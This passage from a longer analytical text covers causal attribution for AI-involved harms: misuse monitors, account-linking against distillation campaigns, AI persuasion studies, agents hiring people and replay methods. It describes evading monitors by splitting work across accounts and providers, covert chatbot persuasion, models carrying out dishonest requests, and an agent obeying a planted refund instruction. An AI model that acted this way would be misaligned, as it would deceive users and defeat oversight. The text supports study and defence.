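Even with all the pieces in one place, a monitor has to choose when to act. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) studies this with about 6,200 transcripts and 17 monitor configurations. Each transcript is a single conversation, so the benchmark shows what happens once someone has joined related sessions, but doesn't test whether a monitor can find them.

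Several monitors separated harmful conversations from benign ones well, with an AUC of about 0.95 on divided tasks. Pramod and colleagues marked a harm window in each harmful conversation, from the agent's first commitment to anything harmful until it carries out the overall goal. Even the best monitor raised its first flag inside this window only about half the time. Nearly all the misplaced flags came too early, often on preparatory steps that did no direct harm. Allowing flags up to four messages before the window raised five monitors' scores by 14 to 27 percentage points. The start of the window is also uncertain. Two AI models that labelled the same 40 conversations chose exactly the same starting message only 67.5% of the time.

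An early flag interrupts someone who may never go further. Pramod and colleagues tested monitors on conversations in which the agent refused as soon as the harmful step came up. With most models, monitors that judged the agent's actions still flagged 28% to 48% of these conversations, although the researchers had set the threshold to flag at most 10% of benign ones. If a stateful monitor stored such flags, they would affect how it judged later sessions, including other people's if it grouped sessions by content.

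### Linking accounts

Magnet's test gave each attacker a single user ID, but real attackers can open many accounts. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes how the company links such accounts. Three Chinese AI companies had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude for training their own models. Investigators connected the accounts through IP addresses and request metadata, and in one campaign through shared payment methods and coordinated timing. Other companies that had seen the same activity sometimes confirmed the link.

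Repetition also made the campaigns easier to detect. One typical prompt was a request for careful data analysis, which is unremarkable on its own but stands out when variations of it arrive tens of thousands of times from hundreds of accounts. In this respect the campaigns were more like the 400 controllers than like a divided task, where each account may do its piece only once.

An account doesn't always correspond to one person either. Anthropic describes a reseller's account that served more than a dozen unrelated customers. Magnet would combine their capabilities into one list and might flag a plot that none of them was pursuing. A customer who spread the same work over a dozen accounts would have a dozen short lists. Isak and Dressman suggest linking users by payment method, device or internet address, which are harder to multiply than user IDs. But one proxy network ran more than 20,000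 fraudulent accounts and mixed its campaign traffic with unrelated customers' requests, so a shared address can also link unrelated users.

Anthropic tries to trace proxy accounts to the organisation behind them and act against all the accounts at once, and it can require suspicious users to prove their identity. But one operator whose accounts it banned in May 2026 regained access within days and later used subscriptions under new identities.

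### Ordinary teams and privacy

Legitimate work is also divided among accounts. Five employees of a security company who test a client's network from their own accounts will make similar, mildly suspicious requests, and a content-based monitor may well put them in one cluster. The second monitor then has to judge from the text whether the client agreed to the test, without access to the contract that would show it. No published false-alarm rate shows how often this would lead to a false alarm. Brown and colleagues drew their benign traffic from recorded coding and web tasks, and Isak and Dressman drew theirs from public chatbot conversations and failed attacks, so neither measured teams working on a shared project.

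Pramod and colleagues call a monitor a "surveillance mechanism over user interactions". Joining sessions broadens that surveillance, because the provider has to keep material from past conversations and use it to judge new ones. Under content-based clustering, a user may be refused because of what strangers wrote, and the provider could not fully explain the refusal without revealing the strangers' conversations. Magnet could in principle delete the text and keep only its list of ones and zeros. That would protect privacy better, but an investigator could no longer check whether a given entry was right.

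Some customers use services that retain no data. In one case in Anthropic's 2026 report, a platform that gave virologists in unsupported regions access to Claude used such a service to hide their requests. Anthropic concludes that safe access to advanced biological abilities requires some data retention, along with checks on accounts and institutions.

### Work divided among providers

A provider can link only the sessions it can see. The same virology platform sent a competitor's model the requests that Claude would refuse, so each company held only part of the record. In another of Anthropic's cases, an app studio ran more than 20 dating apps on which AI personas posed as real people. Claude wrote the personas' messages, another company's model suggested replies for paid workers, and a third model made profile pictures. The deception was "not visible from inside any exchange", and a complete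 set of Claude's sessions would not have included the other models' work.

Anthropic shared its findings with the other developers in the dating-app case and has also passed technical indicators of the distillation campaigns to other laboratories and cloud companies. Indicators such as internet addresses can help another provider recognise the same accounts. Running Magnet across several providers would require a common list of capabilities and a way to tell when users on different services are the same person, and the privacy concerns make this harder to justify. Isak and Dressman leave splitting a task across providers to future work. They expect it to make attacks more successful, since an attacker could send each piece to the model least likely to refuse it.

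Shared records also would not have covered everything the dating-app studio did, because it paid real people to make the live video calls that convinced users the apps were genuine.

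## Influence that passes through people

The people who made those video calls were a channel between the studio and its users. A system can act through a person in three ways. It can hire someone for a step whose purpose they don't know, such as photographing the pressure gauge beside the valve. It can persuade the operator that opening the valve is safe. Or it can write the release order and leave the operator to approve it.

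Each route passes through a human act, and causes are much harder to trace from there because people also have reasons of their own. An operator may open the valve partly because the pressure looked high, partly because a colleague did so last week and partly because the controller advised it, without knowing how much the advice mattered. An investigator can't rerun the decision without the advice, because the operator has already read it. The investigator can ask what the operator would have done without it, but the answer is an opinion and may be wrong even if it is sincere.

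The removal test is therefore of little use on a single human decision. Investigators can instead study many people and compare those who received the advice with those who did not.

### Direct and indirect effects

Let X be 1 if the controller advises opening the valve, M be 1 if the operator approves, and Y be 1 if the valve opens. M is a mediator, a variable on the path from a cause to its effect. Write M(x) for what the operator would decide under advice x, and Y(x, m) for what the valve would do given advice x and decision m. With E for the average over all cases,

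total effect = E[Y(1, M(1))] − E[Y(0, M(0))]

direct effect = E[Y(1, M(0))] − E[Y(0, M(0))]

indirect effect = E[Y(0, M(1))] − E[Y(0, M(0))].

Suppose operators approve 30% of the time without advice and 36% of the time with it, and the valve always opens when they approve. Whenever the controller gives advice, it also signals the valve directly, and this signal opens the valve in 5% of the cases where the operator refuses.

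For the direct effect, the signal goes out but operators decide as if they had received no advice. They refuse 70% of the time, and the signal opens the valve in 5% of those cases, which adds 3.5 percentage points. For the indirect effect, operators receive the advice but the valve gets no signal, which adds 36 − 30 = 6 points. With both, the valve opens in 36% + 5% × 64% = 39.2% of cases, so the total effect is 9.2 points. The direct and indirect effects add up to 9.5 points, slightly more than the total, because the signal matters only when an operator refuses, and the advice makes refusals rarer.

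If the controller has no signal of its own, the direct effect is zero and all 6 points pass through the operator. Comparing only cases in which operators made the same decision will then show no effect of the advice, because holding that decision fixed blocks the only route by which the controller acts. The mistake is easy to make because it looks like careful statistical control.

Randomising the advice is enough to measure its total effect. Splitting that effect into parts takes stronger assumptions, because nobody randomised the operators' decisions. If an alarm makes operators more willing to approve and can also open the valve by itself, some of the alarm's effect will look like an effect of their decisions. The usual calculation also assumes that the advice doesn't change anything else that affects both the decision and the valve, such as how long the operator stays at the controls.

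### The probability of necessity

A total effect of 6 points describes a population. An investigator usually has one approval to explain. The probability of necessity is the chance that someone who received the advice and approved would not have approved without it. If p₁ is the approval rate with advice and p₀ the rate without it, Jin Tian and Judea Pearl showed that this probability lies between

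max(0, (p₁ − p₀)/p₁) and min(1, (1 − p₀)/p₁).

Here the lower bound is 0.06/0.36 = 1/6. The upper bound is 1, because 0.70/0.36 is more than 1. The range is so wide because an experiment shows each person either with advice or without it, never both. Two very different populations of 100 people would give the same results:

| What the person would do | Fewest swayed | Most swayed |
|---|---|---|
| Approve either way | 30 | 0 |
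| Approve only with advice | 6 | 36 |
| Approve only without advice | 0 | 30 |
| Refuse either way | 64 | 34 |

In both columns, 36 people approve if they get the advice and 30 approve if they don't. In the first column, the advice causes six of the 36 approvals. In the second, it causes all 36, but it also stops 30 other people from approving.

These bounds assume that people receive the advice at random, or that the two groups are comparable in every other way that matters. They also assume that one person's advice does not affect another person's decision. The case under investigation has to resemble those in the experiment, including in the kind of advice given, and the experiment has to be large enough to establish both rates. With 10,000 people in each group, a difference of 6 points is about nine times its standard error, so chance is not a plausible explanation. At least 600 of the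 3,600 approvals in the advised group would then be due to the advice, but the experiment could not show which ones.

If the investigator can also rule out people who refuse because of the advice (the monotonicity assumption), the lower bound becomes the exact answer. Each approval then has a 1 in 6 chance of being due to the advice, which would not satisfy a court that asks whether the advice more likely than not caused the approval. The lower bound exceeds one half only if the advice more than doubles the approval rate.

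Knowing more about the people can narrow the range for the probability that advice caused an approval. Suppose half the operators are experienced and approve 50% of the time with or without advice, while the other half are new and go from 10% without advice to 22% with it. The averages are still 30% and 36%. But the lower bound is zero for an experienced operator and 0.12/0.22, or about 55%, for a new one, so the advice probably did cause a new operator's approval. Checking a staff list could therefore settle a question that a much larger experiment would leave open if it didn't record who was new.

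### Open and covert persuasion

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) measured how far AI can move opinions when people agree to talk to it. Their four experiments covered 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, talked to a randomly assigned AI or human persuader, and rated it again. A control group chatted about a nonpolitical topic.

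| Human persuaders | Their effect, in points | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

In the fourth experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to charity. Compared with the control group, the AI raised the average gift by 21.3 pence and professional canvassers raised it by 6.6 pence.

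The probability of necessity also applies here, but the comparison is with a human persuader instead of no advice. Among people who began opposed to a proposal, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, against 24% to 34% after talking to a human, depending on the group. If those rates are taken at face value, the minimum share of the AI's converts who would not have changed sides after talking to a human ranges from 29% to 50% across the groups, though the experiment can't identify which converts those were.

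Hackenburg and colleagues also looked for a mediator of the AI's advantage over human persuaders. The AI replied almost instantly with 294 words on average, while elite debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers held the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters, and its checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12. After adjusting for the number of claims, they found no clear difference between AI and human persuaders. Most of the AI's advantage may therefore come from the number of claims it makes. But the researchers did not assign that number at random, and their limits also changed the length and timing of replies, so the share of the advantage due to the number of claims is less certain than the total effect.

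Participants were poor judges of what had influenced them. The share of false claims in a conversation barely correlated (0.05) with a participant's sense that the other side had lied. The AI's effect also shrank, from 12.9 points to 1.9 among participants who answered again five to ten months later, so a late investigation could easily miss an influence that had been strong when the decision was made.

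Those participants had agreed to talk about politics. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested what happens when a chatbot people already use starts trying to change their views without telling them. They built a chatbot and gave 3,160 people four weeks to get used to it. For the next eight weeks, a randomly chosen group used a version that argued against each person's view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally. The others used an unmodified chatbot, and some of them finished with one openly persuasive conversation.

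Covert persuasion moved support for a $1,500 monthly payment by about 1 percentage point, compared with 21 points for the single open conversation. The interval for the covert effect ran from −1.6 to 3.7 points, so the effect may have been zero, although a more sensitive three-question scale detected a shift of 0.034 standard deviations.

Part of the reason is that the chatbot seldom had an opportunity to bring up basic income. It did so in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the group never saw it mentioned. But even for people who did receive a persuasive conversation, Velez and colleagues estimated an effect of 0.068 standard deviations, far below the 0.36 from the open one. This estimate assumes that the altered instructions could change opinions only through those conversations.

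An average effect of 1 point would be very hard to prove from opinions alone, and proving it would reveal almost nothing about any one voter. The chatbot's side of the conversation is much easier to study. Velez and colleagues replayed participants' earlier conversations under the persuasive instructions to predict how often the chatbot would bring up basic income. People in the top third of these predictions later had 1.87 persuasive conversations on average, against 0.78 in the bottom third. They also suggest that outside auditors could look for changes in how a chatbot answers the same questions. Replay can therefore show how a chatbot was set up to influence people, but not whether it persuaded a particular person.

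### AI agents that hire people

A hired person only needs to be persuaded that the pay is acceptable. Built In's *At RentAHuman, AI Is the Boss and Humans Are ‘Meatworkers’* describes an online marketplace where AI agents search for workers, book them and pay them from a digital wallet. Typical jobs include collecting packages, attending meetings and taking photographs.

RentAHuman's site advertises more than 787,000 profiles, but a profile shows only that someone signed up, and there is far less evidence of finished work. Mehta and Deshkumar (2026), in *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, collected the 303 listings visible on 20 February 2026, shortly after the launch. Workers had sent 50,953 applications. Requesters had marked 37 listings as completed, but 35 of those showed no filled worker slots. YeckehZaare (2026), in *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings*, gathered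 981 listings on 31 May, all but one from the same site, and requesters had already cancelled 531 of them. That study examined what requesters asked for, so it doesn't show how many jobs anyone carried out.

It is also unclear how many of the employers are AI agents. Mehta and Deshkumar found that 99 of their 303 listings had come through interfaces meant for software, although a person can use those too. The site labeled the poster as human in 300 of the 303 listings, including all 99. In the later sample, YeckehZaare counted 72 listings with an agent or bot label among 779 genuine task advertisements, and those 72 were posted under only 20 displayed names. Workers can't rely on these labels to find out whose plan they are joining.

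An investigator has more evidence to work with. The marketplace's server assigns an account prefix according to how the poster logged in, which is better evidence than a label the poster may have chosen. Payments and messages can also be traced to an account. Many advertisements require proof of the work, including photographs in 37.1% of the 779 and something that identified the worker in 30.9%. Such a job may leave a fuller record than a conversation that changed someone's mind, but much of that record identifies the worker rather than the principal.

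### Innocent agents and informed acts

Criminal law has long dealt with people who carry out one step without knowing what it is for. In *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, Krook (2026) applies the doctrine of the innocent agent to people whom AI agents hire. In the English case of *Saunders and Archer*, a husband gave his wife a poisoned apple. She ate some of it and passed the rest to their child, who died. The husband was guilty of murder and the wife was not. The law treats an innocent agent much like an instrument and holds whoever set them to work responsible.

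If an AI agent takes the husband's place, there may be no guilty person to find. Krook points out that software cannot have a guilty mind in law, and that its user may have asked only for something legal. However, a worker who suspects a crime and chooses not to ask may be guilty through wilful ignorance.

Hart and Honoré, who first described the NESS test, argued that a free, deliberate and informed act by a second person normally displaces the first person as the cause. The House of Lords applied this rule in *Kennedy (No 2)* (2007), where a man had supplied a drug to someone who then took it and died. It held that a supplier is never guilty of manslaughter when a fully informed and responsible adult freely takes the drug. The supplier avoids liability even though the removal test identifies him as a cause, since there would have been no death without the supply. This differs from the case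 of redundant controllers, who avoid liability because the test does not identify any of them as a cause.

English courts have recently disagreed about what "informed" means. Peter Farquhar died in 2015, probably from a sedative combined with whisky that Benjamin Field had made available to him. A jury convicted Field of murder. In 2021 appeal judges upheld the conviction, reasoning that Farquhar's choice to drink was not informed because he did not know that Field wanted him dead. The Court of Appeal's full judgment in *Benjamin Luke Field v R* (2026) describes the analogy the 2021 judges relied on, in which someone encourages a weak swimmer into the water with a false promise of rescue. That person's hidden intention makes the swim more dangerous than the swimmer believes.

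The Court of Appeal (2026) rejected that reasoning in Field's case and quashed the conviction, because Farquhar knew he was drinking whisky and Field's secret intention did not change the act. The court also found that the directions had not properly left the jury to decide whether he drank voluntarily. The Supreme Court unanimously dismissed the prosecution's appeal, according to Scottish Legal News (*Supreme Court dismisses Crown appeal over causation in Benjamin Field murder case*). Field now faces a retrial.

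The distinction matters for persuasion. If a controller tells the operator that the valve drains into an empty tank when it drains into the street, the operator doesn't know what opening it will do. If the operator knows where it drains but not that the controller's principal wants a spill, the case is closer to Farquhar's. The principal might still be convicted under English law of encouraging or assisting a crime, but only if the operator's act was a crime, which Farquhar's drinking was not.

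A rule built around one person's choice also works poorly when someone influences thousands of people. Each of the 3,600 approvals in the earlier example could be free, deliberate and informed, even though at least 600 would not have happened without the advice. A principal who knows the rates can count on roughly that many extra approvals. This is a reason to judge the principal's plan by its effect on the whole group, even if the law still treats each approval as the operator's own.

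### Who takes the blame

An operator who only approves proposals may get more blame than their control justified. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this position a moral crumple zone. Just as a car's crumple zone buckles to protect the passengers, the nearest human takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had limited control over it, which protects the system's reputation. Her examples include the Three Mile Island nuclear accident of 1979 and the crash of Air France flight 447 in 2009.

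The word "approved" in a log doesn't show how much control the operator had. An investigator also needs to know what the operator saw, how long they had to decide, whether they could refuse, and how often people in that job do refuse. Planting a few faulty proposals measures the operator's control more directly. If reviewers approve 98% of sound proposals and 95% of faulty ones, their approval is almost no evidence that a proposal was sound, and removing them would have changed little.

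Rubel, Castro and Pham illustrate agency laundering with a department chair who used a hand-picked committee to avoid blame. An employer can use software in the same way. Unlike a crumple zone, which can form without anyone intending it, agency laundering needs someone who benefits from confusion over who is to blame. The two can occur together, as when a company blames the operator for approving an order and the operator blames the software for writing it.

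Handing a task to a machine may make it easier for people to start doing wrong. In *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) gave people tasks in which cheating paid, such as reporting die rolls for money. About 95% were honest when they reported the rolls themselves, but only 12% to 16% were honest when they instead set a machine's goal somewhere between accuracy and profit. An early version, *Experimental evidence that delegating to intelligent machines can increase dishonest behaviour*, reports that requests for cheating rose when people could induce it without telling the machine what to do, whether or not they had chosen to delegate.

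Vague goals also leave poor evidence, because finding an instruction to favour profit doesn't show that anyone gave an instruction to lie. Köbis and colleagues found that language models were far more likely than human agents to carry out explicit, fully dishonest requests. Adding a specific prohibition reduced their compliance but usually didn't eliminate it.

Causal responsibility is not a fixed quantity to share out, so blaming the system need not excuse the person. If the valve opens only when the controller advises it and the operator approves, each is decisive and each has a degree of responsibility of 1. The operator could say that the controller was persuasive, but finding that the controller was a cause does not reduce the operator's responsibility. The same reply applies to an employer who says that the software chose to cheat.

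The reply works less well for compensation, where a larger share for one party can mean a smaller share for another. It also doesn't stop people from using the excuse. But it does let us judge the operator's defence separately from the controller's responsibility. An operator who had ten seconds and a one-line summary has a better excuse than one who had an hour and all the pressure readings, however persuasive the advice was.

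## Finding a responsible group by removing parts together and re-running

Programs and AI agents are easier to study than human operators because we can often re-run them with some parts missing. Removing several parts at once, called joint removal, can identify a responsible group even when removing each part alone does not. The main difficulty is choosing which parts to remove.

On the day when all five controllers signalled, any three of them were enough to open the valve, which makes ten sufficient groups. To keep the valve shut, the investigator has to break all ten by removing at least one member of each. Removing controllers 1 and 2 breaks nine groups but leaves controllers 3, 4 and 5, which still open the valve. Removing 1, 2 and 3 breaks all ten. In any system, a removal stops the outcome only if it breaks every group that was sufficient to produce it.

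Five controllers form only 25 groups of one, two or three, so an investigator can try them all. A system of 1,000 parts has 166,167,000 groups of three. At one run per second, trying them all would take more than five years.

### How hard the general problem is

Working out what caused an outcome can be hard even for an investigator who has all the equations and needs no physical tests. Computer scientists measure this difficulty by a problem's hardest cases. A problem is in the class NP if a proposed answer can be checked quickly, meaning in time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. NP-complete problems are the hardest in that class, and nobody knows a quick method that solves every case of one.

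*The Computational Complexity of Structure-Based Causality* (Aleksandrowicz, Chockler and colleagues, 2014) gives the results for the first two versions of the Halpern-Pearl definition, and Halpern gives those for the modified version.

| Version | Deciding whether a set of parts is a cause | Deciding whether one part is a cause |
|---|---|---|
| 2001 | Causes are always single parts | Σ₂ᴾ-complete, or NP-complete if every variable has two values |
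| 2005 | D₂ᴾ-complete | Σ₂ᴾ-complete |
| 2015 (modified) | D₁ᴾ-complete | NP-complete |

For a Σ₂ᴾ-complete problem, checking a proposed answer can be as hard as solving an NP-complete problem. The two D classes combine a search for a witness set with a check that no smaller part of the cause would be enough.

Halpern's proof shows why the search is hard even for one part. Suppose a master switch turns on a row of relays. Everything is off, and the investigator wants to know whether the switch being off kept an alarm silent. Turning the switch on also turns on every relay except those the investigator holds in their recorded off position. The alarm sounds only if the resulting pattern of relays satisfies a logical formula. Finding a witness set, the set of relays to hold off, therefore means finding a pattern that satisfies the formula, which is an NP-complete problem.

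The original valve is much easier because it is monotone, meaning that once it has shut, removing more controllers never reopens it. Several methods use this property to avoid trying every group.

### Group testing

The economist Robert Dorfman proposed group testing in 1943 to screen army recruits for syphilis. A laboratory mixes several blood samples and tests the mixture, and a negative result clears everyone who gave a sample. An investigator can similarly remove a batch of parts and re-run the system. If the outcome still happens and the system is monotone, meaning that removing more parts never brings the outcome back, no part in the batch was decisive by itself.

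To find one decisive part among 1,000:

1. Remove half of the parts and re-run.
2. If the outcome stops, the decisive part is in that half. If it doesn't, the part is in the other half.
3. Split the half that contains it, and repeat until one part is left.

Finding one decisive part among 1,000 by repeated halving takes at most ten runs, because ten halvings can distinguish 1,024 parts. If there are ten decisive parts, the investigator can leave each one in place once it is found and search again, which takes about 110 runs. With Dorfman's method, the investigator removes 100 batches of ten, one batch per run, then tests each member of the batches that mattered. That takes up to 200 runs, but all the runs in each stage can happen at the same time.

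Halving can fail when parts are redundant. Suppose the five controllers are hidden among 1,000 parts. One half must contain at least three controllers, so removing that half shuts the valve. But if the next split puts two controllers in one quarter and one in the other, removing either quarter leaves the valve open, and the search can't narrow any further.

The reverse test can find parts that are each sufficient alone, such as two copies of the same planted instruction. The investigator runs one batch without the others, but keeps anything the outcome always needs, such as the valve's power supply. If the outcome happens, the batch contains a sufficient part or group of parts.

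### Delta debugging

Andreas Zeller introduced delta debugging in 1999 to find which of many changes had broken a program. It doesn't require any part to be decisive or sufficient alone. Its standard form looks for a small group that still produces the outcome:

1. Split the current set of parts into two chunks.
2. Run each chunk alone. If one produces the outcome, keep only that chunk and return to step 1.
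3. Otherwise, run the set without each chunk in turn. If the outcome still happens, discard the missing chunk and continue with the rest.
4. If no chunk can go, split the set into smaller chunks and repeat steps 2 and 3. Stop when no single part can go.

Suppose the search first splits the valve's controllers into two chunks, with 1 and 2 in the first and 3, 4 and 5 in the second. The second chunk opens the valve on its own, so the search continues with those three. Removing any one of them now shuts the valve, so the search ends.

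This result is a sufficient group. To find a group whose removal stops the outcome, an investigator can start with everything removed and put back as much as possible without causing the outcome. The simplest version restores one part at a time and removes it again if the outcome returns. With controllers 1 and 2 back, the valve stays shut. Adding any one of 3, 4 or 5 would open it, so those three stay out. This takes one run per part, so 1,000 parts take 1,000 runs. In a monotone system, the group left out contains no unnecessary parts, as the third condition of Halpern's definition requires.

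However, the search finds only one group, and which one depends on the order in which the parts are put back. A different order would have found controllers 1, 2 and 3, so the result doesn't show that controllers 1 and 2 mattered less. The group also may not be the smallest. If the list includes the valve's power supply and the investigator puts it back first, the search ends with three controllers, even though removing the power supply alone would have been enough.

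Zeller's method of splitting into chunks can be much faster. It needs about 20 runs if one of 1,000 parts is responsible, but about a million in the worst case.

### Combinatorial test designs

A combinatorial test design fixes the runs in advance so that they cover every small group. Suppose the investigator divides 1,000 parts into six blocks and removes each possible set of three blocks, one set per run. Any three parts lie in at most three blocks, so these 20 runs cover all 166,167,000 groups of three parts. If the system is monotone and the outcome happens in all 20 runs, no group of three or fewer can be responsible.

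But each of those runs removes about 500 parts, so the outcome may stop only because the system no longer works. Smaller blocks reduce this problem but need more runs. With 30 blocks, there are 4,060 runs, each removing about 100 parts. If the outcome stops in one of them, delta debugging can search the parts removed in that run.

Software testers often use a covering array, a set of runs that includes every on/off combination for every small group of parts. Fourteen runs are enough to cover every pair among 1,000 parts. In research at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, most software failures involved only one or two settings, and none needed more than six. This supports testing small groups after an accident, but someone who deliberately arranges redundancy can spread it across a larger number of parts.

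A set of runs that covers every on/off combination for each pair of parts can entirely miss an effect that depends on parity. For three controllers, four runs are enough: none signals, only 1 and 2 signal, only 1 and 3 signal, and only 2 and 3 signal. The number of signals is even in every run, so a valve that opens only on odd numbers never opens.

Parity also breaks the assumption that the system is monotone. If all three controllers signal, removing one shuts the valve, but removing two leaves it open. A group test that removes controllers 1 and 2 together would therefore wrongly rule out both.

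| Method | Runs for 1,000 parts | What it finds in a monotone system | With parity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trying every group of three | 166,167,000 | Every responsible group of that size | Can miss parts that are decisive alone |
| Group testing by halving | About 10 per decisive part | Parts that are decisive alone | Can clear decisive parts |
| Putting parts back one at a time | 1,000 | One responsible group | Can name too large a group |
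| Removing three of six blocks | 20 | Whether groups of up to three can be ruled out | Can clear decisive parts |

Also removing each part on its own takes another 1,000 runs and would identify all three controllers in the parity case. But this fails if each controller also has a backup.

### Joint removal in a simulated payment system

Sharma (2026), in *CausalLoss-Fin*, tested joint removal on simulated payments in which messages could arrive late, twice or not at all. A program handled each payment and sometimes lost money. Sharma repaired the message faults in groups of up to three, starting with the smallest groups, and re-ran the program to see whether the loss disappeared.

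In 70 of the test cases, Sharma had planted two faults, either of which would have caused the loss alone. Repairing one fault at a time never found the cause in these cases, while the group search always did. The group search also averaged 2.3 re-runs per case, compared with 8.4 for repairing every fault separately, because it could stop once a repair worked.

Each case had at most 12 faults, so there were at most 298 groups of up to three to try. The program was also deterministic, so every re-run was exact. In 320 cases without planted faults, no group larger than two was needed, so the limit of three never affected the result. The experiment shows that searching small groups can take little compute, but it doesn't show that this would hold with 1,000 parts or with language models.

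### Causal Agent Replay

Shah's Causal Agent Replay, published in June 2026, deals with agents whose decisions are partly random. It represents a recorded run as

τ = [s₀, (a₁, o₁), (a₂, o₂), …, (aₙ, oₙ), y],

where s₀ is the starting state, aₖ is the agent's action at step k, oₖ is the result the agent gets back, and y scores the outcome from 0 to 1. The agent draws each action from a probability distribution that depends on everything before it.

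At a given step, an investigator can sample the agent's action again, force a particular action, replace a tool's result, edit the history the agent sees, or switch to another model from that step onwards. To find the responsible step, Shah keeps the earlier actions as recorded, lets the agent choose again at step k, and runs it to the end. Repeating this many times gives the share of re-runs that end badly.

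Suppose the agent that paid a refund after reading a planted instruction has a 60% chance of deciding to pay and always carries out its decision.

| Step redrawn | Re-runs in which the refund is paid |
|---|---|
| 1. Look up the purchase | 60% |
| 2. Decide to refund it | 60% |
| 3. Issue the refund | 100% |
| 4. Write a confirmation | 100% |

Looking up the purchase appears to matter as much as the decision, but only because re-running from step 1 also gives the agent a new choice at step 2. Shah therefore looks for the point of commitment, the latest step at which choosing again still clearly changes the outcome, which here is step 2. If 30 of 50 re-runs from step 2 end in a refund, the 95% interval for the refund rate is roughly 46% to 72%, well below the 100% rate from step 3.

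Running forward in this way also tests some groups of decisions together. If the agent made two separate decisions and either alone would have paid the refund, redrawing only the second would change nothing, while redrawing the first would give the agent a new choice at both. The rule would then identify the first decision but not the second.

Redrawing a decision works poorly if the agent nearly always makes the same one. If the planted instruction succeeds 98% of the time, there is a 36% chance that all 50 re-runs from step 2 end in a refund, which would make the decision look irrelevant. Sharma notes that redrawing never changes anything in a deterministic program. In both cases, replacing the message that carried the instruction would be a better test.

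Shah tested Causal Agent Replay on two small artificial systems with known causes. In the first, the middle of three steps decided the outcome, and the method identified it. In the second, the outcome was bad only if two steps both went wrong. The single-step effects there added up to more than the true total, so the method also estimates Shapley values. Neither test shows how well the method works on real language-model agents.

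### Models that do not repeat themselves

Re-running an agent without changing anything may still produce a different result. Shah notes that hosted models' outputs can vary even at temperature zero, a setting meant to remove randomness, because the order of arithmetic operations depends on what else the server is processing. Causal Agent Replay is designed to measure how often replayed actions match the originals, but Pakhomov and Nijkamp point out that Shah's paper doesn't report this rate.

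Pakhomov and Nijkamp tested replay without a language model, using a fixed procedure and tools that failed at random. They saved 24 states and restored each one several times. The restored copies always agreed with each other, but they differed from the original run for 9 of the states when tools failed 5% of the time and for 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. This happened because the snapshots left out the position in the stream of random numbers. When that position was saved too, all 24 states matched the original run.

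An investigator needs to replay the unaltered case first and compare it with the recorded run step by step. Comparing the copies only with each other would have missed the error, and so would comparing final scores, which never differed.

Du and Chen (2026), in *Audita*, claim exact replay only for fixed model weights, seeded environments and re-runs carried out one at a time on an otherwise idle server. For hosted models, they repeat each test and report a confidence interval. This repetition multiplies the number of runs a group search needs, so twenty block removals with 50 re-runs each require 1,000 runs.

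### Judging from the log alone

Asking a language model to read the log and name the responsible step takes much less computation than re-running the system. The Who&When benchmark tests this on 184 failed runs, 126 from automatically generated teams of agents and 58 from hand-built systems. In 2025, the best methods of this kind named the right agent in 53.5% of cases and the right step in 14.2%.

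These scores have since risen considerably. *CoLFA* (Luo, Ling and Fang, 2026) traces back from the final result through handoffs between agents and repeated pieces of text, then shows a model the steps that seem connected. With this method, Claude Sonnet 5.5 found the right agent in 69.57% of runs and the right step in 46.20%, compared with 28.26% for the step when it read the complete log. GLM-5.3-Flash, using the same method, found the right step in 46.74% of runs.

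Luo and colleagues gave the models the correct answer to each task, which an investigator may not have. They withheld the answers on LongRCA, a benchmark of 1,140 runs averaging 156 steps, where their best result was 23.60%. Allowing an error of up to five steps raised this to 36.23%.

Higher scores on planted errors can be misleading. Duan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *RecordRoute*, trained a small model that found 90.86% of the errors planted in *Who&When Pro* runs. It still found 86.75% when the task description was removed and the content words were hidden, so it may have learned to recognise the style of an inserted error. On natural failures, it found the right step in 27.06% of cases from one benchmark and 37.46% from a part of *Who&When*.

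A method can also guess the answer from its position. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, found that always naming the last step was right 67% to 96% of the time on their data. This rule did little better than chance on failures where replay could confirm a decisive step. Only 66 of their 596 failures had such a step. In most of the others, the agent gave up while the task was still possible.

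*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* argues that failures often have several plausible explanations, and that much of the apparent weakness of language models comes from benchmarks that accept only one. This problem would be especially bad when causes are redundant, since a model could name controller 2 and be marked wrong because the answer key lists controller 1. A model that reads the logs can still help by suggesting which parts to remove first, as long as the investigator tests its suggestions.

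### What replay cannot settle

Other agents may compensate for a removal. If one agent is missing, an orchestrator can give its work to another, just as controller 4 signalled when one of the first three did not. The investigator can prevent this by replaying the other agents' original messages, but a recorded reply may make no sense in the changed conversation. Pakhomov and Nijkamp describe a similar problem, in which correcting an error in the agent's history without undoing the damage it caused creates a situation the agent could never have encountered.

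Both versions are therefore worth running. Letting the other parts react shows whether the harm would have happened anyway. Holding them fixed tests whether the removed part contributed to the harm that actually happened, provided the fixed messages still make sense.

Re-running is also difficult with closed models, because their providers can change or withdraw them. A re-run on a newer model doesn't show what the old one would have done. Liu and Li (2026) add in *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* that the text of a conversation doesn't preserve hidden state or the condition of outside services at the time.

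Physical effects are even harder to repeat. Nobody can release the valve's contents onto the same people again, and paying another refund would change the account under investigation. Shah's demonstrations use simulated tools and don't cover real side effects. A simulation of the valve is only as reliable as its assumed threshold.

### Reporting a failed search

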